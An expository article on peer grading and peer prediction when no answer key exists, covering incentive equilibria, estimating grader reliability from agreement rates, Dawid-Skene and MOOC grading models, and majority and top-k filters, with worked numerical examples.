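# Peer Grading and Peer Prediction Without Ground Truth

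## The problem of judging work when no answer key exists

In peer grading, the people who do a task judge one another's work. Teachers of large courses use it to mark essays, and firms that buy labelled data use it to check the labellers. Peer prediction is a family of rules for paying such graders. The organiser pays each grader by a formula that compares their report with those of others, designed so that honest and careful judgement earns the most. Both methods exist because the organiser has no list of correct judgements to check anyone against.

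Suppose a requester, the person or firm that posts work on a crowdsourcing site, pays a thousand workers to write a short essay each. She cannot read them all, or she lacks the expertise to tell a sound essay from one that is merely fluent. So she sends every essay to three other workers and asks each for a verdict, "high" or "low". She now has three thousand verdicts that she cannot check any more than she could check the essays.

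Such arrangements are common in language model training. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI projects that can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. Reviewers are also expected to catch colleagues who let an AI do the job, but they have to rely on their own impressions because their instructions forbid detection software as unreliable. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar project run with volunteers. More than 13,500 people wrote messages for a training dataset and rated and ranked each other's messages, producing 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers earned extra points when others ranked their replies highly and could lose points when others marked them as spam. A "Trollboard" listed the people who had drawn the most complaints so that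 moderators could investigate. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same structure in conference reviewing, classroom peer assessment and human feedback on language models. In all three, graders perceive quality imperfectly, though more accurately when they work harder, and often no objective truth is available to check them against.

Requesters can make a small answer key and mix test questions into the work, but *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) gives two reasons why this is often troublesome. Experts have to supply the answers, which costs money, and workers discuss the test questions with each other, so the requester must keep replacing the questions. In other cases, no answer key is available. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, list several. The "quality"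 of a product may have no objective measure. A measure may exist but stay private, as when only the owners of a machine know how often it breaks down. The outcome may depend on the report itself, as when a member of an admissions committee can veto a candidate and so will always turn out to have been "right" about the rejection. The truth may also come out too late to motivate anybody now. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds the case in which the truth would make the reward worthless. If a firm will pay an adviser only after the quarter ends, the adviser has every reason to report zero risk of bankruptcy this quarter, because the fee would be worthless if the firm went bankrupt.

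The requester with her three thousand verdicts needs to find out how good each essay is, how good each grader is, and why a grader would bother to read closely and then tell the truth. These questions are hard to answer separately. She could count each grader's mistakes if she knew which essays were good, and could give some verdicts more weight if she knew which graders were reliable. But she knows neither, and sees only who agreed with whom. When two graders approve an essay that a third rejects, either the two or the third may have been careless. Any inference from agreement also assumes that the graders looked at the essay.

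There is some reason to doubt that graders will examine the work carefully. Lehmann argues that if looking takes any effort, and the organiser gives the same reward for a considered report as for a thoughtless one, then a grader who cares only about the reward will not look. Cox quotes an anonymous contractor, with experience at several AI companies, who admitted to choosing ratings at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Staff at the news site Slashdot, according to Miller and colleagues, noticed users entering ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments. Lehmann's argument does not describe people in general, since Miller and colleagues also cite a large sample of eBay trades from 1999 in which more than half drew unpaid feedback. But volunteered feedback may still be dishonest, because raters soften bad verdicts out of kindness or fear that the other party will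 retaliate.

Graders also seem to rate differently depending on what they expect their ratings to be used for. *Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage and colleagues, 2016) reports a two-week field experiment with 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers were split at random into two groups, and in both they rated samples of one another's work without knowing whose it was. In one group the ratings moved people up or down through public levels, while in the other they had no consequences. The researchers also planted tasks with known answers to measure each worker's true accuracy. The correlation between a worker's accuracy and average rating was 0.36 in the group with levels and 0.18, which was not statistically significant, in the group without. This contrast is only suggestive, because one correlation being significant and the other not doesn't establish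 that the two differ, and even 0.36 is a loose fit. There is firmer evidence that workers rated more leniently when the ratings had no consequences. On a four-point scale, the average rating was 3.0 in that group and 2.5 in the group with levels, a difference well beyond chance.

Whiting and colleagues also had workers review the reviews to guard against unfair graders. Miller and colleagues had already objected to this method when Slashdot used it, because someone must in turn motivate the people who rate the ratings, and their effort might have gone into grading more work.

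### Signals, reports and equilibria

The *ground truth* about an item is the correct judgement of it, which the organiser would check reports against if she had it. A *grader* examines the item and forms a private impression, the *signal*, which may be mistaken. The grader then gives the organiser a *report*, which may differ from the signal. A report can therefore be honest but wrong, or dishonest but right by luck. The *contributor* is the person who produced the work, and in many schemes everybody is both a grader and a contributor.

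When the organiser pays graders by comparing their reports, each grader's earnings depend on what the others do, so the graders are playing a game in the economist's sense. Two ideas from game theory describe what such a scheme can guarantee. A *dominant strategy* is one that is best for a person whatever everyone else does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a weaker condition, a combination of strategies, one for each person, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left, but neither is a dominant strategy because the best side to drive on depends on which side other people use.

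If the organiser can learn the truth, even if only later, she can pay each grader according to how close the report came to it. Lehmann notes that honesty is then a dominant strategy, at least for graders who care only about their average earnings, and he therefore advises against comparing graders with one another whenever verification is possible. Without the truth, the usual guarantee is only a *truthful equilibrium*, in which each grader does best by reporting their signal, provided the others report theirs. The same payment rule may also have other equilibria, including *uninformative equilibria*, in which graders report without regard to the item and none of them gains by being the only one to look at it.

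An equilibrium can also be too weak to be useful. Miller and colleagues point out that if the organiser pays nothing, truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium, but so is every other pattern of reporting, because no grader can gain by changing their report. They wanted a *strict* equilibrium, in which, if the others report truthfully, a grader expects to do worse by reporting anything else.

### Judging objects and judging rivals

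The graders discussed so far have no stake in the verdict itself. A worker who labels a photograph, or a customer who reviews a toaster, gains nothing from one answer rather than another. This is the usual setting of peer prediction. *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes it from a second setting, in which participants judge one another and their judgements decide who gets a prize, a grade or a loan. Choosing winners this way is called *peer selection*.

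"Peer" means different things in peer prediction and peer selection. In peer prediction, a peer is a fellow grader, and the organiser assesses a grader's report by comparing it with a peer's report on the same item, which can be an object such as a toaster. In peer selection, the peer is the person being judged.

Judges who compete with the people they judge can also have a reason to lie, even if they have examined the work carefully. Suppose three colleagues compete for one award, each may nominate any number of the others, and the most nominations win. A nominates B and C, B nominates C, and C thinks both A and B deserve nomination. If C nominates both, B and C tie with two nominations each and must draw lots. If C leaves B out, C wins outright. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) models the purest form of this situation, where the voters are the candidates and each values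 being selected at one and anything else at zero.

Research on grading among rivals relies mostly on *impartial rules*, under which no participant's reports can change that participant's own chance of being selected. Such a rule removes the motive to lie but gives no motive to tell the truth. Olckers and Walsh observe that a participant who cares only about winning is then indifferent between the truth and any other report. A peer-prediction payment does give graders a motive to tell the truth, but its basic version assumes that they have no outside interest in the answer. Miller and colleagues suggest making the payment large enough to outweigh such an interest, which requires the organiser to know roughly how large that interest is.

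Many real schemes fall in between. The OpenAssistant volunteers ranked replies by people on the same leaderboards. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, workers normally graded those one level below them, which limited grading between direct rivals. Even so, one worker complained that reviewers were being harsh to prove they deserved their own rank.

The survey also distinguishes cases by what there is to know. Participants may hold mere opinions about who deserves a prize, or there may be a fact on which they would all agree if they saw clearly, or a fact that the organiser could also verify with extra work, as an instructor can by regrading an essay. Olckers and Walsh think paying for truthfulness is poorly suited to pure opinion, because anyone can claim that a report is a sincere view. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a payment for exactly that case. The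 disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a formula that compares reports can work without an underlying fact, but only if one person's sincere opinion carries some information about what others will say. It cannot work where tastes are wholly unrelated.

The two lines of research have separate origins. Payments for unverifiable reports go back to two methods. Prelec's method favours answers that prove more common than the respondents collectively predicted. The other is the peer-prediction method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, which circulated in 2004 and was published in a journal in 2005. Impartial selection took shape from about 2011, when a paper that Alon and colleagues had first posted in 2009 appeared at a conference. Olckers and Walsh credit that paper with starting the search for impartial rules that come close to the best possible choice. They credit Holzman and Moulin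 with starting the study of which desirable properties an impartial rule can have.

### Two graders and one item

Miller and colleagues explain their method with an example small enough to work by hand. An item is good or bad, each with probability 0.5. A grader who examines it sees either "high" or "low", and the probability of seeing "high" is 0.85 for a good item and 0.45 for a bad one. All the graders and the organiser know these numbers, an assumption called the *common prior*. Given the item's true quality, the graders err independently.

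Suppose half of all items are good, and a grader sees "high" for 85% of good items and 45% of bad ones. A single grader then sees "high" with probability 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.65, and "low" with probability 0.35. Because bad items so often look high, a "high" is only weak evidence that an item is good, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.425 / 0.65, or about 0.65. A "low" reduces it to 0.075 / 0.35, or about 0.21. If graders make errors independently, the probability after two highs and a low is about 0.49, so the item is slightly more likely to be bad than good even though most graders saw "high".

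For two graders, one works out each combination separately for good and bad items and averages the results:

- Both see "high": 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.4625.
- Both see "low": 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.1625.
- The first sees "high" and the second "low": 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.1875. The reverse case has the same probability.

| | Second grader sees high | Second grader sees low | Total |
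|---|---|---|---|
| First grader sees high | 0.4625 | 0.1875 | 0.65 |
| First grader sees low | 0.1875 | 0.1625 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |

Each row also gives what the first grader should expect of the second. After a "high", the chance that the second grader saw "high" too is 0.4625 / 0.65 = 0.71. After a "low" it is 0.1875 / 0.35 = 0.54. (The 2004 text prints 0.51 for the first of these, a slip: its own terms add up to 0.71, the value it uses from then on.)

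If the signals were unrelated, both figures would be 0.65. They differ because the two graders looked at the same item, and a payment formula can use that difference without anyone learning whether the item was good. Two honest graders agree 62.5 percent of the time, only 8 points more often than two who never looked and said "high" at random 65 percent of the time, who would agree 54.5 percent of the time. A grader who has just seen "low" should still think there is a 0.54 probability that the other saw "high", so a bonus for matching would reward her for reporting "high" instead of what she saw.

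## Estimating how reliable each grader is from patterns of agreement

How often two graders agree depends on how accurate each one is. With three graders and enough items, an organiser can work out each grader's accuracy from the agreement rates without knowing any correct answers. This assumes that graders report what they saw.

We code every "yes" as +1 and every "no" as −1. We assume that each grader has a fixed accuracy p, the same whether the right answer is yes or no, and that graders err independently of one another. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, measure a grader's reliability as a = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one who guesses at random and −1 for one who is always wrong.

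The product of two graders' answers to the same item is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Each answer equals the correct answer multiplied by +1 if the grader got it right, or by −1 if not. The correct answer therefore appears twice in the product and cancels out, since +1 and −1 both square to 1. Over many items, the average product for graders 1 and 2, written c₁₂, comes to a₁ × a₂.

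One pair is not enough. An average of 0.48 fits graders with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 (0.8 × 0.6), but it fits accuracies of 0.98 and 0.75 equally well (0.96 × 0.5). A third grader adds two more averages, which makes three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ gives a₁² × a₂ × a₃, and dividing by c₂₃ removes the other two graders:

a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

For example, three graders with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have a values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The organiser sees only that graders 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of items, graders 1 and 3 on 58 percent, and graders 2 and 3 on 56 percent. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.16 and c₂₃ = 0.12. Then a₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and the first grader's accuracy is 0.9. Swapping the indices in the same formula gives accuracies of 0.8 for grader 2 and 0.6 for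 grader 3.

She can then use the accuracies to weight the graders' votes. Bonald and Combes show that when yes and no are equally common, the best weight is the logarithm of (1 + a) / (1 − a). Here the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. The first weight is larger than the other two combined, so the weighted verdict always matches the first grader's vote. It is right 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.6 percent for a simple majority.

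### When the calculation misleads

The formula gives the square of a₁, so a₁ could be positive or negative. Graders with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates as those in the example, because reversing everybody's answers leaves every product unchanged. No amount of data can distinguish the two groups, so the organiser has to assume something about the graders. Bonald and Combes assume that their average reliability is positive. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, suggest assuming that most of them do better than chance. If most of a class misunderstands a topic badly enough to be wrong more often than right, the assumption fails, and the few students who understand it are rated as the worst graders. A single grader who is usually wrong causes much less trouble, because their products with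 the others average below zero, so the organiser can identify them and reverse their answers.

The formula also needs a lot of data when graders are weak. On 100 shared items, the average product of 0.12 in the example has a standard error of about 0.10, so dividing by it can give an estimate that is far off. Bonald and Combes prove that in the hardest cases the number of items needed rises with the inverse fourth power of the comparison graders' reliability, so halving that reliability takes about sixteen times as many items. Their algorithm therefore compares each grader with the two others that correlate most strongly with each other. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* instead divides all the other graders into pairs, makes an estimate from each pair, and combines the estimates into one with a confidence interval.

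Grading more items does not fix the estimates when graders are not independent. Suppose two graders with an accuracy of 0.6 copy each other, and a third grades honestly with an accuracy of 0.9. The copiers always agree, so c₁₂ = 1. Each agrees with the honest grader as often as their real accuracies imply, so c₁₃ = c₂₃ = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For each copier, the formula gives a² = 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1, an accuracy of 1.0. For the honest grader, it gives a² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1 = 0.0256, so a = 0.16 and the accuracy is 0.58. The copiers' votes then get infinite weight, so the combined verdict is right 60 percent of the time, even though the honest grader is right 90 percent of the time.

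Three graders supply three agreement rates for three unknowns, so the organiser has no spare data to check whether their errors are independent. A fourth grader allows a partial check. If all errors are independent, c₁₂ × c₃₄ must equal c₁₃ × c₂₄, since each is the product of all four reliabilities. Copying between graders 1 and 2 makes c₁₂ × c₃₄ too large, but so does copying between graders 3 and 4, so the imbalance alone doesn't show which pair copied. Parisi and colleagues extend this idea to large groups. They show that independent graders produce a single pattern in the table of correlations, and that a "cartel" working towards its own preferred answers adds a second. Their weighting method, unlike majority voting, can withstand a cartel whose members are unknown, provided it is small enough.

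Graders can make the same errors without copying each other. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, recall a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard names, and so agreed more often than their accuracy warranted. Language models used as judges have a similar problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that these judges share pretraining data, model families and later training. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested whether panels of different models could reproduce the pattern of disagreement among people, and found that correlated errors severely limited them. To address this problem, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates the dependence among judges instead of assuming their errors are independent.

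### Dawid and Skene's method

A single accuracy per grader is often too crude. A doctor may recognise nearly every healthy patient but miss half the sick ones, and many judgements have more than two possible answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with both difficulties in a study of errors in patient records. They gave each grader a table of error rates, one row for each true category, showing how often that grader reports each category when that row's category is correct. Their method for filling in the tables, *expectation-maximisation*, alternates between judging the graders and judging the items:

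1. Guess the category of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each grader reported each category for items of each kind. Count also how common each category is. (This is the maximisation step.)
3. Return to the items. For each category an item might belong to, multiply the category's frequency by the probability, read from each grader's table, of the report that grader gave. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. (This is the expectation step.)
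4. Repeat the counting with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example in which category 1 covers 20 percent of all items and category 2 covers the other 80 percent. Two graders report category 1 for an item and a third reports category 2. If the item belongs to category 1, these reports have probabilities of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1 in the tables, and 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. If it belongs to category 2, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Rescaling the two products to sum to 1 gives category 2 a probability of 0.89, although two of the three graders chose category 1. In the next round of counting, the third grader's report adds 0.89 to the tally of correct answers for category 2 and 0.11 to the tally of errors on category 1.

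The tables also let the organiser extract information from poor graders. A grader who is consistently too generous can still be informative, even if they agree with few colleagues, because the calculation allows for the generosity. Someone who reports category 1 for 90 percent of items, whatever their true category, has two identical rows, so their reports cancel out of the calculation. The reversal problem remains, however, and Passonneau and Carpenter note that the model can't separate truth from lies if too many graders are adversarial.

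Dawid and Skene called the procedure slow but sure. Each round makes the observed reports more probable under the model, but Parisi and colleagues warn that the procedure often stops at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The result therefore depends on the starting guess, and they found that their correlation-based weights gave a better start than majority voting.

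Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of 45 English words in sentences, with reports from up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. The project cost less than half as much as conventional annotation. For most sentences, the model assigned a very high probability to one meaning, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. However, the model calculated these probabilities by assuming that the workers' errors were independent, so they are only as reliable as that assumption.

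Estimating a full table also requires many reports from each grader. On a five-point scale, the table contains twenty separate error rates, and four marked essays are too few to estimate a student's rates. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe simpler versions, including one that uses the same table for everybody and one that pulls each grader's table towards the group's. Their software starts by assuming that graders are right 60 percent of the time, but gives this assumption only about as much weight as eight observations. This makes the estimates more stable when data are scarce, and also assumes that graders do better than chance.

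### Models for course grades

Peer grades in a course are usually numbers, so graders can differ in harshness as well as care. In *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, Piech, Do and colleagues (2013) developed models for massive open online courses, where staff can't read most of the work. In their basic model, a peer grade is the submission's true score, plus the grader's *bias* (the number of points by which they habitually mark up or down), plus random noise. "Reliability" here means consistency, measured as the inverse of the noise's variance. A grader who always adds exactly eight points has a large bias but is perfectly reliable, and the organiser can correct their grades by subtracting eight.

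Estimating the biases requires the true scores, and estimating the true scores requires the biases, so the calculation is again circular. Piech and colleagues mostly used *Gibbs sampling*, which repeatedly draws a new random value for each unknown, given the current values of the others. The collected draws show how uncertain each grade is. Expectation-maximisation gave nearly identical accuracy and took seven seconds instead of five minutes, but it doesn't produce uncertainty ranges as naturally.

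One extension carries a grader's bias over from week to week, because biases on consecutive assignments had a correlation of 0.33. The other ties a grader's reliability to the grade on their own work.

CrowdGrader, a tool that Luca de Alfaro and Michael Shavlovsky presented in 2014, uses one of several methods that reweight graders in rounds. These methods start with the average grade for each submission and measure how far each grader's marks are from the averages. They then give more weight to graders whose marks are closer, recalculate the averages, and repeat. If a grader's own mark counts towards the average, a small advantage can grow, because the extra weight pulls the average towards that grader's mark and makes their errors look even smaller. Comparing each grader with an average of the other graders' marks removes this direct feedback.

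Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* that methods producing a single best estimate can be overconfident. The data may show that one of several students is reliable without showing which one, but a single estimate still identifies one of them as reliable.

Toby Walsh's PeerRank, also from 2014, weights graders by the grades they themselves receive. Suppose an essay gets 0.9 from a student whose own grade is 0.8, and 0.5 from a student whose own grade is 0.4. The plain average is 0.7, but the weighted average is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) / 1.2, or about 0.77. The new grade changes the essay author's weight as a grader, which changes other students' grades, so the calculation repeats until the grades settle. Olckers and Walsh classify both CrowdGrader and PeerRank as schemes that reward participants for agreeing with the consensus, which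 leaves both vulnerable to errors that graders share.

PeerRank also assumes that people who do good work are good judges of it, but the evidence for this is modest. Piech and colleagues found that students with better grades were generally more reliable graders, although the very best were less accurate than those just below them. Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015), in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, found a correlation of only −0.10 between students' homework grades and the size of their grading errors. Students did that homework in groups, so the grades were a poor measure of individual performance, but the correlation with individual exam results was still only −0.28. Zarkoob and colleagues found that linking reliability to students' own grades didn't help.

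### Asking for rankings instead of scores

A harsh grader and a lenient one may give the same two essays very different marks and still agree on which is better. In *ordinal* peer grading, students therefore only rank submissions, so uniform differences in harshness don't matter. The organiser must then merge many short rankings into one.

The Borda count is the simplest way to combine the graders' rankings. A submission earns a point for every other submission that a grader placed below it, so the best in a ranking of five earns four points and the worst earns none. The organiser then adds up the points from all graders. Karthik Raman and Thorsten Joachims proposed several more elaborate methods for peer grading in 2014. One of them, the *Bradley–Terry model*, assumes that each submission has a hidden quality score. A grader ranks the better of two submissions first with probability 1 /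 (1 + e^(−r × d)), where d is the difference in quality and r is the grader's reliability. If d = 1, a grader with r = 1 gets the order right 73 percent of the time, and one with r = 3 gets it right 95 percent of the time. The organiser searches for the scores and reliabilities that best fit the rankings.

A ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, or whether the whole class did well. To turn it into grades, the organiser has to assume how scores are spread. Olckers and Walsh quote the makers of CrowdGrader, who said students were uneasy about ranking and saw it as too blunt to distinguish a near-tie from the gap between an excellent program and one that didn't run.

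### Tests against a plain average

Piech and colleagues tested their models on two runs of an online course in human-computer interaction, with 63,199 peer grades from 7,240 students. Students each marked five submissions per assignment, and an ordinary submission received four grades. Unknown to the students, one of the five came from a handful of submissions that the organisers sent to about 160 graders each, on average. The researchers took the mean of these grades as the submission's true score. For each of these submissions, they then drew four grades at random, 3,000 times, and measured how close each method came to that mean. The baseline was the platform's existing rule, the median of four grades. Errors in the table are root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

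| Method | First run: error | First run: within 10 points | Second run: error | Second run: within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of four grades | 7.95 | 81% | 6.43 | 88% |
| Correction for bias only | 5.42 | 92% | 4.84 | 96% |
| Bias and reliability | 5.40 | 94% | 4.81 | 96% |
| Bias carried over between weeks | 5.40 | 94% | 4.75 | 97% |
| Reliability tied to the grader's own grade | 5.30 | 95% | 4.73 | 97% |

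The best model reduced the error by 33 percent in the first run and 26 percent in the second. The paper reports 31 percent for the second run, but that doesn't match its own figures. The bias-only model achieved nearly all of the reduction, and estimating how consistent each grader was added almost nothing. In simulations, reliability estimates made a notable difference only when students graded more than about ten assignments. Adding a fifth grade per submission helped more than estimating reliability, cutting the best model's error to 4.19 in the first run and 4.36 in the second.

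Two choices in this test favour the models. First, the median of four grades ignores how scores are usually distributed, whereas every model pulls extreme results towards the class average, so some of the apparent gain from correcting bias may have come from that. Second, the test treated the students' own consensus as the truth, so a mistake that most students made would have counted as correct. Piech and colleagues chose this standard because they attributed gaps between staff and student grades to ambiguous marking instructions. They cite an estimate that 43 percent of submissions in the course got a peer grade more than ten points away from the staff grade.

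Sajjadi and colleagues ran a stricter test in an algorithms course at the University of Hamburg in the winter of 2014–15. The course had 219 active participants, who worked in 79 groups on 19 exercises. For each exercise, students normally used a sample solution to mark two other groups' submissions, which gave each submission about six peer grades, and they also marked their own group's work. Six teaching assistants also graded every submission, and their grades served as the standard. The plain mean of the peer grades was at least as accurate as models of bias and reliability like those of Piech and colleagues, ranking methods, and versions that learned from some of the assistants' grades.

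The same models had worked well on artificial data, where one of them needed only four grades per submission to match the mean of nine. Sajjadi and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the difference. Students had marked about 57 submissions each, so data were not scarce, and few seemed to have graded at random. Adding noise to the artificial reference grades, to imitate inconsistent assistants, didn't remove the models' advantage. The real grades did differ from the artificial ones in the kind of error they contained. Students' biases were mostly small, so correcting for bias, the most useful correction, could make little difference. Students also gave moderate or high marks to some submissions that the assistants had given zero, typically because many reviewers had missed the error in a wrong solution. A student who spots such an error looks unreliable because the other reviewers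 disagree, as with the two copiers.

Rankings did worse than scores in Hamburg. For most exercises the researchers derived the rankings from numerical marks, and all the ordinal methods did significantly worse than the mean when they used peer grades alone. One reason is that a student who marks two submissions supplies only one comparison. When students marked five, which yields ten comparisons, the ordinal methods improved substantially. Students gave actual rankings on two exercises, and the Borda count matched the elaborate models on one and beat them on the other. Many students said they had made less effort when they only had to rank.

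These results conflict less than they seem to. Correcting for harshness can help when graders differ mainly in taste or strictness, as they may when judging web designs, but it can't help much when they lack the knowledge to see that a proof is wrong. Sajjadi and colleagues suggest that their negative finding may be specific to courses of that sort.

More recent models are more detailed, but the evidence that they beat a plain average is still weak. *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades* (2024) allows for dependence that arises because every student both gives and receives grades, and reports more accurate combined grades. Zarkoob and colleagues add a probability that a grader made no effort, treating each grade as either a real judgement or a draw from a "low-effort" distribution centred on the class average. A simpler model may rate students as reliable when they skip the reading and report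 something close to the class average, because that will rarely be far from other people's marks. Zarkoob and colleagues also allow for rounding, since two graders who give 3 and 4 may both have thought the essay worth about 3.5.

They fitted the model to four runs of a computing ethics course. Each run had about 120 students writing 11 weekly essays, and produced between 6,088 and 7,068 peer grades. Assistants had checked only an unrepresentative sample of essays, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy directly and instead measured how well the model predicted peer grades they had held back. Allowing for rounding improved the predictions in all four runs, and allowing for low effort improved them significantly in two. Removing either feature changed final grades by an average of 0.05 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. However, a model can predict peer grades well and still get the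 final grade wrong, because students may share a misconception that affects their grading in a predictable way.

They measured accuracy in simulated classes. The correlation between the model's ranking of graders by reliability and their true order rose from 0.6 after one week of data to 0.9 after eight, but the essay grades hardly improved. Adding graders per essay helped the grades much more, reducing the average error from 0.52 points with one grader to 0.41 with four and below 0.2 with 32, compared with 0.48 for a simulated teaching assistant working alone. The simulated graders erred independently, as the model assumes. But in Hamburg, adding graders from the same class would not have corrected the grade of a submission whose mistake most of the class had overlooked.

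## Keeping the work that a majority or the top-ranked peers approve

The requester with three thousand verdicts still has to decide which essays to keep and which workers to hire again. The rule she uses for this is a *filter*. Judgements go in, and a set of accepted items or trusted people comes out. She might use any of these:

- A *majority filter* keeps every item that more than half of its graders approve.
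- A *top-k filter* ranks items by their average peer score and keeps the best k, say the best 50.
- A *selected-graders filter* ranks the graders and counts only the judgements of the highest-rated ones.

A majority filter accepts more essays when the batch is better, while a top-k filter always keeps k essays, even if the whole batch is bad.

### Majority votes

Suppose each grader is right with probability 0.7 and the graders err independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so its accuracy is 0.784. With five graders, the majority's accuracy is 0.837. But if each grader is right with probability only 0.4, the majority is less accurate than a single grader, and its accuracy falls to 0.352 with three graders and 0.317 with five.

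Shared errors remove most of the gain even when graders are better than chance. Suppose a quarter of the essays contain a plausible mistake that only one grader in ten notices, while graders judge the other essays correctly 90 percent of the time. Each grader is still right 70 percent of the time overall.

| | One grader | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.7, independent errors | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
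| Accuracy 0.4, independent errors | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 |
| Accuracy 0.7 overall, shared blind spot | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.746 |

With the blind spot, the majority's accuracy can never exceed 0.75, however many graders vote. On the deceptive essays, a majority of five is wrong more than 99 percent of the time, so the few graders who notice the mistake are nearly always outvoted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017) describes this as a general problem with voting, which favours shallow information that most people share over specialised knowledge. Adjusting for people's confidence does not reliably correct this bias. The paper proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict, which requires asking graders an extra question.

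How often the majority is right varies widely. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used 14 sets of human forecasts whose outcomes were later known. The majority was right on 86 to 96 percent of questions in the seven sets from large forecasting contests, but on only 58 to 76 percent in the seven from smaller studies. *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions* (Lee and Lee, 2017) examined nine domains and found that the relationship between a majority's size and its accuracy followed many different patterns. A requester therefore can't convert a four-to-one vote into a probability that the majority is right unless she knows how often such majorities are right in her kind of work.

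A crowd's advantage may be more that it is consistent than that it is exceptionally accurate. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, the crowd's answer was on average more accurate than about 65 percent of individual answers across a thousand questions in 50 subject areas. It was at least modestly better than average on every question, while even the best individuals sometimes did badly.

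### Where to set the cut-off

The requester doesn't have to use a simple majority. With three graders of accuracy 0.7 who err independently, she could require one, two or three approvals:

| Approvals required | Good essays accepted | Bad essays accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 97% | 66% |
| At least two | 78% | 22% |
| All three | 34% | 3% |

Each step down the table rejects more bad work but also more good work. If an editor will check the accepted essays, a low bar may be best, because the editor can remove bad essays but can't recover discarded ones. If the essays go straight to a customer, the requester may prefer a high bar, even if it rejects two thirds of the good essays. Adding graders makes it possible to keep more good work while accepting less bad work, provided the graders' errors are independent. A majority of five accepts 84 percent of good essays and 16 percent of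 bad ones.

The right cut-off also depends on how common good work is. If only 100 of 1,000 essays are good, requiring two approvals keeps 78 good essays and 194 bad ones. When good work is rare, even a very accurate crowd can accept a noticeable share of bad work. Volunteers at Cochrane Crowd sort citations of medical research to find reports of randomised controlled trials. *Working with a new kind of team* compared their collective decisions on 6,041 records with experts' decisions. The crowd missed four trial reports and wrongly accepted 58 other records, so it classified about 99 percent of each kind correctly. Those percentages imply that only about 440 of the records were trial reports, and that roughly one in nine of the records the crowd accepted was not.

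### Top-ranked items

An item's peer score is partly quality and partly luck, and a top-k filter selects for both. Suppose the true quality of essays follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each grader adds independent noise with the same spread. Averaging three graders divides the variance of the noise by three. The expected quality of an essay, measured from the mean, is then its score multiplied by

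variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of averaged noise) = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75

An essay that scores 2 units above the mean therefore has an expected quality only 1.5 units above it. This is *regression to the mean*, and it happens because the highest scores tend to go to essays that were both good and lucky in their graders. With a single grader the multiplier is 0.5, so the expected quality of the same essay is only 1 unit above the mean.

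If every essay has three graders, this doesn't change their order, but it does make the cut-off less meaningful. When one essay scores 2.0 and another 1.8, there is only about a 58 percent chance that the first is really better. If the number of graders varies, ranking by the plain average can put essays in the wrong order. A score of 2.0 from one grader implies an expected quality of 1.0, while 1.6 from three graders implies 1.2. The requester should therefore shrink each score towards the mean before ranking them.

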